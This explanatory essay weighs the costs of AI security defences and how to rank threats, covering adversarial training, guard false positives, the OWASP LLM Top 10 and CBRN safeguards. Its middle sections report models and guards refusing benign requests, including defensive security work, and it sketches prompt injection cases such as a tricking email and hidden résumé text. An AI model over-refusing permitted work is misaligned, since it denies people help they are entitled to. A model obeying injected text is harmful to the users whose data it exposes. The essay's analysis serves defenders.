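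A cheap check saves little if it flags too much. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested a lightweight guard that looks for risk building up over a conversation. When set to catch 90% of attacks, it also flagged two-thirds of harmless conversations chosen to resemble them. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, made no mistakes when it read the same conversations in full, but the paper rules it out for routine use because of its price, delay and effect on privacy.

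### The accuracy cost of adversarial training

Adversarial training uses up the same allowance for errors, because it makes a classifier misjudge more ordinary photographs and so turn away more honest customers. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that on some tasks no training method can make a classifier robust without this loss of accuracy.

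Their task has the same ingredients as Tramèr and Boneh's: one strong feature that is right with probability p, and many weak features that an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse. If a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then:

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

Suppose p is 95% and the classifier is 99% accurate. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, but the classifier is wrong on only 1%. So when the strong feature and the weak ones disagree, the classifier can follow the strong one at most a fifth of the time. The attacker creates this same disagreement on the 95% of inputs where the strong feature is right. The classifier gets at most a fifth of those right, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. If its ordinary accuracy is 96% instead, the limit rises to 76%.

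Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the conflict into a setting that developers can adjust. They split the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that a permitted alteration could push across the decision boundary. The TRADES training method penalises differences between the model's outputs for the original and altered images, and the developer chooses the penalty's weight. The table gives results on CIFAR10, where an undefended network of the same design had an ordinary error of 4.7%.

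| Weight on robustness | Ordinary error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4% | 39.5% | 50.9% |
| 6 | 15.1% | 28.3% | 43.4% |

Raising the weight from 1 to 6 reduces correct answers by 3.7 per hundred ordinary images and increases them by 7.5 per hundred attacked ones. If every mistake is equally harmful, the change is worthwhile only when attackers alter more than a third of all images. If a mistake under attack is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the change is worthwhile once they alter about one image in 200.

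Computing is another expense. Zhang and colleagues noted that adversarial training was typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training, although other researchers had already proposed much faster versions.

### Is the accuracy cost inherent?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues worried that designers would give up on robustness if it reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs, which vastly outnumber attacks. They argued that for images this trade-off comes from training methods and is not inherent.

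Their argument depends on the distance between classes. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, about seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031. If every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, a classifier can assign each input to the class with the nearest member. An alteration smaller than r leaves the input less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, well above the attack limit.

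This proves that an accurate and robust classifier exists if the classes really are that far apart, but it does not show how to train one. The distances were measured only between images in the dataset, and uncollected images from different classes may be closer together. Still, Yang and colleagues found signs that training was at fault. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of its training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images.

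They then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. On photographs of house numbers, this raised a TRADES network's ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout reached 96.7% ordinary accuracy, so about half of the original gap remained.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a fair attack. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, the attacker sometimes alters an input so that all the evidence favours the other label. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that such an input is not a proper adversarial example, because the paper's definition requires the true label to stay the same.

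Standard image tests have a similar problem. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) asked a few people and GPT-4 to classify CIFAR10 images that had fooled a leading model. They recognised the attacked versions much less often than the originals, and the paper estimates average human accuracy on the attacked test set at about 90%. Some of the remaining errors may therefore be on images that no longer clearly show the labelled object.

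The loss of usefulness has persisted, whatever its cause. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with undefended models of the same or a similar design.

| Images and attack | Models | Average ordinary accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 noise | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ noise | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
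| ImageNet, ℓ∞ noise | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ noise | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |

In about half of these comparisons, the undefended result comes from a similar design because nobody had published one for the exact design. Among exact matches alone, average losses range from 4.0 to 14.0 points. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2024.

Better methods have nevertheless improved both ordinary and robust accuracy. The most robust model on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ noise had an ordinary accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.3%, compared with 84.9% and 56.6% for the more robust TRADES network in 2019. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Alignment* that weakening the alterations applied to training images near the decision boundary improved ordinary accuracy and barely changed robustness. So training methods cause at least part of the loss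 of ordinary accuracy on photographs, but how much would remain with ideal training is unknown.

### Harmless requests that language models refuse

For language models, the equivalent loss of usefulness comes from refusing harmless requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three places where refusals can happen: a classifier that checks the request, the model itself, and a filter that checks the finished answer. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, a classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and the model refused another 6.2%. Retraining the model to refuse less would therefore not affect the classifier's blocks, which make up almost three-quarters of these refusals.

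The figures depend heavily on the test. The same study found that models themselves refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, an older set, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder one. Neither range predicts how many ordinary customers a service would refuse.

*PGuard* (2026) comes closer by using real harmless traffic. Versions of its guard blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of text requests and 2.3% to 2.8% of answers. A service that checked both would block between 4% and 8% of harmless exchanges, depending on how often both checks blocked the same exchange. Even the low end exceeds the shop's 2% allowance. For traffic that included images, the guard blocked at most 0.6% of requests.

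A defence with a low refusal rate may also stop fewer attacks. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a guard called Llama Guard rejected 1.8% of 1,805 harmless prompts, while two rivals rejected less than 0.2%. The rivals rejected fewer because they were more permissive, and they also stopped fewer attacks. *RefusalBench* (2026) found a much wider spread in refusal rates in biology. Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier Anthropic model, refused 91.7% of benign research prompts, whereas Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of all the prompts, including the more sensitive ones.

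Using a general-purpose language model as a judge can cause an especially large loss of usefulness. In *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026), such a judge blocked 17% to 54% of harmless tasks given to teams of AI agents. On a coding test, this cut the teams' accuracy by 24.4 percentage points. A guard designed for these teams blocked 3% of the same coding tasks.

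### Delay and computing

When checks run one after another, their delays add up, so five checks of 0.2 seconds each take one second. Running them at the same time cuts the wait to 0.2 seconds but saves no computing, and the service pays for all five even when the first would have been enough to decide.

Defences vary widely in how much delay they add. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a guard that typically decides in 22 milliseconds, which few customers would notice. In a small test of 238 harmless requests, it wrongly flagged one (0.4%), compared with 35.7% for an untuned model that was just as fast. Tuning a guard to its task can reduce errors without adding delay, though it takes suitable examples and staff time.

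At the other extreme, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested safeguards for agents that carry out physical tasks. One safeguard made the agent take 20 times as long on safe tasks, and another 15 times. Wrongly blocked instructions reduced task completion more than these delays did. The agent finished 61.9% of safe tasks without a safeguard, 59.2% with one that had a false positive rate of 2.7%, and 45.2% with one that had a rate of 26.8%.

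### What Moonshot gave up to limit hacking

A developer can also give up some usefulness before release by leaving a dangerous skill out of a model. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify it. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the environments used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), while keeping general coding skills.

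Moonshot's test required models to find and exploit real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the new model's gain over Kimi K3.

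Attackers lose little if they can keep trying. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but two independent attempts at each task would raise the released model's success rate to 96%. Repeated attempts may help less in practice, because the model may be unable to do some tasks however often it tries. Attackers could also use DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7% of the tasks, or try to retrain Kimi in the missing skills.

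Moonshot had reason to change the training data instead of relying on refusals. According to NIST, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks when US and UK government evaluators tested it. A developer also cannot recall an open model or update every copy after release. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

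The cuts also make the model less useful to legitimate security workers. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old programs that get little attention. If the cuts made the model worse at finding flaws, defenders could suffer more than attackers, because an attacker may need only one flaw, while a defender who relied on the released model would miss about 19 out of 100 instead of nine or ten. If the cuts mainly reduced the model's ability to exploit flaws, defenders would lose less, because they can often repair a flaw without building a working attack. The test combines both skills, so we can't tell from its score which of these happened.

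Refusals harm the same people in a different way. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 real requests from a US competition in which students defend computer networks. Models refused requests containing security terms 2.72 times as often as requests that meant the same thing in neutral words. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software. Stating that the work was authorised made refusals more likely. A security worker who describes the job openly may therefore get less help than an attacker who has learned to avoid security terms.

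## Ranking threats by how likely and how harmful they are

Because defences draw on the same allowance of errors, delay and money, a team has to decide which threats deserve it first. The usual starting point is expected loss, the average harm a threat would cause if the same situation arose many times:

expected loss = likelihood × harm

Suppose 90% of attacks on the online shop's assistant are attempts to get false refunds and 10% are attempts to steal customer data. Each successful refund fraud costs the shop $40, and each successful data theft costs $100. If both kinds of attack are equally likely to succeed, the expected loss from refund fraud is 3.6 times that from data theft (0.9 × 40 = 36 versus 0.1 × 100 = 10), so refund fraud ranks first.

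This order depends on the $100 estimate for data theft, which is the figure the shop knows least about. Its accounts show what a refund costs, but the cost of data theft includes complaints, legal advice, perhaps a fine, and the customers who never come back. If the true cost is $400, data theft has a weight of 40 and moves into first place. Likelihood is just as easy to get wrong. Counting attempts is not enough, because data theft would also come first if attempts at it succeeded four times as often as attempts at refund fraud.

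### Ranking defences instead of threats

The largest threat may also be the hardest to reduce. Suppose the shop's best defence against data theft is to require a login before the assistant opens an order, which would prevent 80% of the theft. Its best defence against refund fraud is a slightly better photograph checker, which would prevent only 10% of the fraud. With the original figures, the login would remove 8 units of expected loss (80% of 10) and the photograph checker would remove 3.6 (10% of 36). The shop should start with the login, even though refund fraud is the larger threat.

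This choice also depends much less on the shop's guess about the loss from each data theft. The ranking of the two threats reverses when that loss reaches $360, but the ranking of the two defences reverses only if it falls below $45. A shop that knows only that a theft costs between $100 and $400 can therefore still rank the defences, even though it can't rank the threats.

Defences also differ in price, so the better measure is risk removed per unit of cost:

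priority = (expected loss removed − expected loss added) / cost

"Expected loss added" covers side effects, such as the leak of training records that often follows adversarial training. "Cost" includes turning away or delaying honest customers. In the shop's case, the login still ranks above the photograph checker unless it costs more than 2.2 times as much.

Choosing by this ratio can go wrong because a defence can't be bought in part. With a budget of 10, a defence that costs 4 and removes 6 has a better ratio than one that costs 10 and removes 12, but buying it first leaves too little for the other. Defences against the same attack also overlap. Two that each stop 80% of attacks stop 96% together if their failures are independent, so the second adds only 16 percentage points. The shop should therefore recalculate its priorities after each purchase.

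### The Gordon–Loeb model

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Gordon and Loeb asked how much an organisation should spend on protecting one set of information. Their model gives the net benefit of spending an amount z:

net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

Here v is the probability of a breach with no extra spending, S(z, v) is the probability that remains after spending z, and L is the loss from a breach. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the probability of a breach by less than the one before. The best amount to spend is therefore where the last dollar reduces expected loss by exactly one dollar.

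One of the breach functions they consider is S = v / (1 + αz), where α measures how effective the spending is. Suppose the shop suffers 1,000 successful attacks a year, so that refund fraud costs it $36,000 and data theft $10,000. Suppose also, unlike in the earlier example, that the first $1,000 spent on either threat would halve the loss from it, which makes α 0.001. The best amount to spend on refund fraud is $5,000, which cuts the loss to $6,000. Another $1,000 would save only $857. The best amount for data theft is about $2,160.

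If the shop has only $3,800 for both threats, it does best by spending about $2,800 on refund fraud and $1,000 on data theft, because at that split the last dollar spent on each saves the same amount. When returns diminish like this, a team should divide its budget among threats rather than finish with the top one before starting on the next.

Gordon and Loeb proved that the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss for the two families of breach function they studied. This limit doesn't hold in general, although security managers sometimes treat it as a rule. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed a function that meets the original assumptions and justifies spending up to 50% of the expected loss.

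Another of Gordon and Loeb's results is more useful for choosing between threats. In one of their two families, the best amount to spend first rises with vulnerability, then falls to zero as a breach becomes almost certain, because protection becomes too expensive for what it achieves. However, the model assumes that attackers' behaviour is fixed, and nobody has a reliable value of α for a filter against prompt injection.

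### How OWASP ranked the risks in 2026

A team with few incident records of its own can use somebody else's ranking. The best known for language models is the *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, which OWASP (2026) updated in August. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes, and the new one also uses incident records.

According to ReversingLabs, a security company that interviewed the project's founder, Steve Wilson, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It used software classifiers to identify the 6,639 incidents with enough detail to sort. The ranking gave three-quarters of the weight to votes from hundreds of practitioners and one quarter to the incidents.

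| 2026 rank | Risk | What it means | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input makes the model behave in ways the developer did not intend | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The system reveals private or confidential data | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | Outside models, data or software are compromised | 3 |
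| 5 | Data and model poisoning | An attacker tampers with training | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Requests use up excessive computing or money, or copy the model | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | People or software act on a wrong answer | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | The model reveals its instructions or other hidden text | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The document store that the model searches has flaws | 8 |
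| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it | 5 |

OWASP's "prompt injection" includes text from the user, so it covers many jailbreaks as well as instructions hidden in documents. Even so, the category would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Misinformation showed the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency ranked about the same in both.

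The project leaders gave the votes more weight because the list is meant to express a consensus, which one unusual year of incidents could otherwise override. If votes and incidents use the same scale, a risk that trails another in the votes can outrank it only if its lead in incidents is more than three times the gap in votes. With equal weights, its lead in incidents would only have to be larger than that gap. Prompt injection's first place therefore depends heavily on the weighting, which is a matter of judgement.

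The ranking combines votes and incident counts, neither of which measures expected loss. Each voter decides how much weight to give likelihood, harm and personal concern. An incident count leaves out how much harm was done and how many exposed systems were unharmed. The shop can use the list to check that it hasn't overlooked a kind of risk, but it can learn little about its own losses from the order.

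### What three surveys of practitioners found

Three surveys from 2026 show how much a ranking depends on who answers and what they are asked. Markovic describes the largest, by the consultancy PwC, in *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (2026). Loukides, of the publisher O'Reilly, discusses a smaller one in *The State of AI Security* (2026), and Markovic gives its main figures in *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (2026). Zeltser summarises the third, which he ran with Sounil Yu, in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (2026).

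| Survey | Who answered | Main worries |
|---|---|---|
| PwC, May to July | 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries | AI-directed botnets, altered inputs that fool a model, and data poisoning |
| O'Reilly, September | 209 security professionals | Data leaking through commercial AI tools (49%), staff trusting unchecked output (49%) |
| Zeltser and Yu, launched in July | More than 300 security professionals | Data flowing through agents, and the credentials agents use |

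Evasion and poisoning are the classic subjects of adversarial machine learning, and each was in the top five for more than half of the leaders PwC asked about AI-enabled attacks. The security professionals O'Reilly surveyed worried most about colleagues pasting company data into chatbots, and only 11% named prompt injection, which OWASP ranks as the top risk.

Sampling error cannot explain a difference that large. If the 209 people were a random sample, 11% (23 people) would mean the true share was probably between 7% and 15%. But these are probably not random samples, and the questions differed. The leaders PwC surveyed ranked attacks, while Zeltser and Yu asked which parts of an AI system caused most worry. Half of the security and technology executives in PwC's survey also put attacks on AI systems among their five largest gaps in readiness. That doesn't show they thought such attacks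 were likely, because executives can be badly prepared for an unlikely attack.

The O'Reilly figures also show that the most common attacks are not always the ones that worry people most. In the past year, 55% of respondents had encountered phishing messages written by AI, more than any other AI-assisted attack, yet only about a quarter listed them as a main concern. Loukides suspects that respondents are used to them, because staff receive training and filters catch many of the messages. If so, respondents are judging the risk that remains after existing defences, which is useful for deciding which defences to add but not which to remove.

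The sources agree most clearly about agents. Among agent risks, O'Reilly's respondents worried most about excessive permissions and agents with no obvious owner. Zeltser and Yu's respondents often named agents' credentials, and OWASP moved excessive agency up three places, with support from both votes and incidents. These groups probably read the same news and attend the same conferences, so their opinions are not independent, but the incident record provides some separate evidence.

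Surveys can also give some evidence of how well a defence works. At companies with a comprehensive policy on AI use, 17% of O'Reilly's respondents described the use of unapproved tools as widespread, compared with 35% at companies with a basic policy. Writing a better policy costs little, so it would rank high by the shop's ratio even if it caused only part of that difference. But the comparison does not show that the policy caused any of it, because companies that write thorough policies may also train and supervise their staff better.

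### Why prompt injection has so few recorded incidents

OWASP's explanation for the gap between votes and incidents is that teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so few successful attacks reach a public database. Invicti reports that the list calls this a "defense effect". It is one of several possible explanations, because an attack has to pass through several stages before it becomes an entry in the count:

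recorded incidents = attempts × share that succeed × share made public × share filed as prompt injection

The table uses invented numbers to show how four very different situations could each produce ten recorded incidents.

| Explanation | Attempts | Succeed | Made public | Filed as prompt injection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good defence | 100,000 | 0.1% | 20% | 50% | 100 |
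| Under-reporting | 100,000 | 2% | 1% | 50% | 2,000 |
| Misclassification | 100,000 | 0.5% | 20% | 10% | 500 |
| Few attempts, so voters overrate the threat | 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100 |

The first and last rows have the same number of successful attacks but warrant opposite decisions. If the defences in the first row lapsed and 10% of attempts succeeded, successful attacks would rise from 100 to 10,000. In the last row, 10% of attempts already succeed, and that produces only 100 successful attacks.

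The evidence that good defence keeps the count low is mixed. Training can greatly reduce a model's weakness to injection, as Guo and colleagues found with GPT-5-Mini. But Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which makes it hard to credit detection for the low count. Zeltser and Yu found that the data flowing through agents, including prompts and retrieved documents, was among the assets least likely to have a dedicated defence. OWASP's explanation may be right about the mature teams it refers to, but many organisations in that survey do not seem to be defending especially hard against injection.

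Companies defend heavily against phishing, yet more than half of O'Reilly's respondents had encountered it, because filters and staff notice the attempts they stop. Similarly, if defences were stopping large numbers of injections, many security teams should have logs of blocked attempts. Published counts of those attempts would be a much better test of the explanation than the number of successful injections.

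Under-reporting almost certainly contributes. Vulnerability databases mainly list flaws in software products, usually with one entry per flaw no matter how often attackers exploit it. A fraudster who tricks the shop's assistant may not have found a flaw in any product, and the shop may never notice. New reporting laws will fill only part of this gap. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*). The law covers products, so it does not apply to a company that has given its agent too many permissions.

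There is also some evidence that attempts are common. Loukides cites research that found hidden text meant to fool AI systems in about one résumé in 100. At that rate, an employer with 10,000 applications would receive about 100 such attempts, and few employers would report any of them to a vulnerability database.

Misclassification is likely too, because prompt injection is a method while several of OWASP's other categories describe a result. Suppose an email tricks the shop's assistant into revealing customers' addresses. An analyst could reasonably file the incident under prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure or excessive agency. Some records name the method, such as one published in October 2026 for a flaw in the software platform GitLab, which the vulnerability database GCVE lists under the title "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". But a report that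 mentioned only the leaked data would give a classifier no reason to count an injection. OWASP could measure how often this happens by having people reread a sample of incidents and assign every category that applies.

Professional habit could explain the other half of the gap, the high vote for prompt injection. Prompt injection has led every edition of the list, and most of the list's voters specialize in attacks. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) argues that they think in terms of attackers and so underrate failures in which the model was simply wrong. This fits both the low vote for misinformation and the lack of concern about injection among O'Reilly's broader group. But the ranking counts incidents, not their costs, so it doesn't support Mend.io's inference that failures without an attacker are the most expensive.

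All of these explanations may be partly true, and the published figures don't show how much each contributes. The weakness of the defence explanation is that it could be used to explain away a low count for any threat. A low count also doesn't justify removing a defence, because that decision depends on how losses with the defence compare with losses without it. The shop can estimate part of that difference by sending test injections to a copy of its assistant that cannot issue real refunds, first with the defence on and then with it off. It can get some idea of how many attempts occur by checking its own mail.

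### Attacks in research and attacks in practice

Researchers' attention is an equally poor guide to likelihood. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The organisations worried most about poisoning, whereas much of the research at the time concerned evasion by small, calculated changes to images.

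Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, who found phishing pages evading a commercial detector with simple tricks, argue in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022) that attackers choose whatever is cheapest. An attacker rarely has reason to calculate the most damaging change to each pixel if blurring a company's logo works. They conclude that a threat model should include what an attack costs the attacker and what a defence costs the defender.

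*Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a survey of 139 practitioners by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, found that people's prior knowledge of machine-learning security influenced how they perceived its threats. This supports the idea that OWASP's voters, who know the subject well, might see more danger than others do. It does not show which group is right, since knowledge could make people less complacent or too alarmed.

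Their later survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared the six most studied attacks with the systems that 271 practitioners used. Every attack was possible against some of these systems, but researchers often gave the attacker information that outsiders seldom have, such as details of the model or its training data. This affects expected loss because an attack that works 90% of the time with that information may hardly work without it.

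Newer evidence suggests that the gap between the attacks researchers study and those criminals use has narrowed for language models. Prompt injection needs no calculation and no access to the model, so both groups can use much the same methods. Poisoning also looks more plausible now that Souly and colleagues have shown how few documents it can take. The gap remains elsewhere. O'Reilly's respondents encountered phishing, the scanning and exploitation of software flaws, and malware written with AI help, all familiar attacks that AI makes easier to carry out.

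Research partly shapes incident collections too. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* (2026), a public dataset sorted by OWASP category, describes its 7,725 entries as "real-world & research incidents". A university team's demonstration and a theft from a company can each add one to that total. Anyone using the dataset to estimate likelihood would need to separate the two kinds of incident, or the count would partly measure what researchers choose to study.

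Past frequency can also be a poor guide to the future. Real attackers had little reason to calculate gradients in 2022 because it took skill and time. Markovic reports PwC's assessment that the most advanced models can now find unknown software flaws and exploit them with minimal human involvement. If such models can do the same for attacks on classifiers, criminals will need less skill and time to use laboratory methods, and estimates based on old records will be too low.

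### Where risk scores come from

Scoring systems offer a number without a long investigation. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. An analyst answers questions about each flaw, such as whether an attacker needs a login and how much confidential data could leak. In version 3.1, each answer has a fixed numerical value, and for a flaw that affects only the vulnerable component the score is:

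score = impact + exploitability (rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10)

Under version 3 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a flaw that anyone can easily exploit over the internet without a login scores 7.5 if it exposes all of a system's confidential data. It scores 9.8 if the attacker can also change the data and shut the system down. The experts who designed the formula chose its constants by judgement rather than from records of losses. Version 4.0, released in 2023, replaced the formula with groups of flaws that experts had ranked by severity.

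The basic CVSS score measures the severity of a flaw, which is only part of its risk. A leak scores 7.5 whether the data is a florist's order list or a hospital's patient records, and whether or not criminals are exploiting it. Analysts also disagree about scores. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found inconsistent ratings even for common types of flaw. When 59 of them later rated the same flaws again, 68% gave different severity ratings.

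Unlike CVSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published vulnerability within the next 30 days. It uses a model trained on past exploitation. Its forecasts are easier to trust than expert scores because anyone with data on exploitation can check them. But it covers only published vulnerabilities, so the shop cannot use it to estimate how likely a fraudster is to email its assistant.

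Many organisations instead use a risk matrix, scoring likelihood and harm from 1 to 5 each and often multiplying the two scores. Suppose the shop scores likelihoods up to 20% as 1 and those above 80% as 5. It scores losses of $11 to $50 as 2, $51 to $250 as 3, and $251 to $1,250 as 4.

| Threat | Likelihood score | Harm score | Matrix result | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund fraud, $40 per success | 5 | 2 | 10 | 36 |
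| Data theft, $100 per success | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Data theft, $400 per success | 1 | 4 | 4 | 40 |

When the loss from data theft quadruples, its expected loss exceeds that of refund fraud, but the matrix still ranks refund fraud far higher. Each score stands for a range, and each range of harm is about five times as high as the one before, so the product of the scores is not proportional to expected loss. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such tables can give the smaller of two risks a higher rating. The problem is worst when the more likely events do much less harm, as in the shop's case.

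### How far to trust a quantitative model

Quantitative risk models keep the original units and include the uncertainty in each input. One widely used method, Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), divides risk into how often losses occur and how large they are, then divides these further until experts can estimate each part. The experts give a range for each input. A computer draws a value from every range, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of possible losses.

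Suppose the shop's experts are 90% sure of each of these ranges for data theft:

- **Attempts a year:** 1,000 to 10,000
- **Share that succeed:** 1% to 10%
- **Loss per success:** $30 to $300

Each input's range spans a factor of ten. If the inputs are independent and follow lognormal distributions (bell curves on a scale where each step multiplies the value), the annual loss has a 90% range from about $1,300 to $70,000, a factor of 54. The median loss is about $9,500, but the expected loss is about $20,000 because a few very bad outcomes raise the average.

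If the shop's accounts show that refund fraud costs $36,000 a year, refund fraud is probably the larger threat, though there is about a one in seven chance that data theft is larger. The login would still prevent more loss on average, stopping about $16,000 of data theft a year, compared with $3,600 of refund fraud for the photograph checker. There is about a 27% chance that data theft costs less than $4,500 a year, in which case the photograph checker would save more.

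The simulation adds no information to the experts' ranges, however precise its figures look. People who say they are 90% sure are often right much less than 90% of the time, so the experts' ranges may be too narrow, which would make the results look more certain than they are. The inputs may also be linked. For example, a newly published attack could increase both the number of attempts and the share that succeed, which would make very large losses more likely than they are in the simulation.

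The shop can check the experts by having them forecast quantities it will soon be able to count, such as next month's fraudulent refund requests, and seeing how often the answers fall within their ranges. It can also use the model to find which input is worth measuring. If the true success rate is about 3%, sending 1,000 realistic test attacks to a copy of the assistant would narrow the estimate of that rate from a tenfold range to roughly a twofold one. The range for the annual loss would then shrink from a factor of 54 to about 28. Most of the remaining uncertainty would come from the number of attempts and the cost of a theft, which the shop cannot measure by testing its own assistant.

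## Defending first against rare but catastrophic misuse

Ranking attacks by expected loss treats a rare disaster and a steady stream of small frauds as equally important if they cause the same average loss. Some developers reject this for the worst harms and defend first against misuse that could kill large numbers of people, even if it is unlikely. Anthropic took this approach in May 2025 with safeguards to stop its AI from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The case for this approach depends on how permanent the losses are, how little anyone knows about their likelihood, and how well a narrow defence can work.

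### Losses that cannot be recovered

Suppose the online shop loses $50,000 a year to fraud and also has a 1% chance each year of a lawsuit that would cost $2 million. The lawsuit's expected loss is $20,000 a year, so fraud ranks first by expected loss. But if the shop has only $500,000, the lawsuit would bankrupt it, leaving no later years over which its losses could average out. The chance of that happening within ten years is almost 10%.

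Permanent losses also leave no room to learn from mistakes. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that older high-risk industries became safer by studying their accidents, but some harms from AI could be irreversible or global. The shop can tighten its refund rules after the first fraud, but society cannot rely on repeated engineered pandemics to improve its defences against them.

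One objection is that expected loss can already account for permanence. Closing the shop would cost its owners all future profits as well as the $2 million. If the total exceeded $5 million, the lawsuit would rank first by expected loss too.

Always defending against the worst harm first can lead to more deaths. Suppose one threat has a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people, while another kills 200 people every year. The first kills 100 people a year on average, so a defender who could stop only one threat and chose the first would, on average, let 100 more people die each year. A million deaths at once may also overwhelm hospitals and governments, which would justify a higher estimate of harm, but the defender would still need to weigh that estimate by likelihood. Frequent harms can also be permanent for their victims, since a leaked medical record can't be made private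 again.

### Likelihoods that nobody can estimate

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) accepts that the company cannot base an estimate of this risk on solid real-world statistics. If experts' estimates of the annual probability range from one in 1,000 to one in a million, the expected loss varies by a factor of 1,000, which is too uncertain to determine how this risk ranks against others.

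A defender can sometimes decide without a precise estimate. A defence is worth its cost if:

p > C / (r × H)

Here p is the annual probability of the catastrophe without the defence, C is the defence's annual cost, r is the share of the risk it removes, and H is the harm. Suppose a defence costs $10 million a year and halves the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. It is worthwhile if p is above one in 50,000. The experts' estimates fall on both sides of that threshold, so they disagree about whether the defence is worthwhile. If it cost a fortieth as much, the threshold would fall to one in two million, and even the most sceptical expert would support it. A cheap defence is therefore especially valuable when the likelihood is unknown.

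This reasoning can justify a defence against almost any imaginable disaster, as long as the harm, H, is large enough. A team that applied it everywhere could spend its whole budget defending against attacks that nobody would ever attempt.

Anthropic limits this problem by choosing a category of harm by severity, then ranking the threats within it by likelihood. It interprets its own standard as a duty to put significant obstacles in the way of the most likely paths to a CBRN weapon, and it declines to guard against every path because the burden would be disproportionate. This is sensible, but the ranking relies on expert judgement about events with almost no precedent. Outsiders also cannot check that judgement, because the company keeps the details of its threat models secret to avoid helping attackers.

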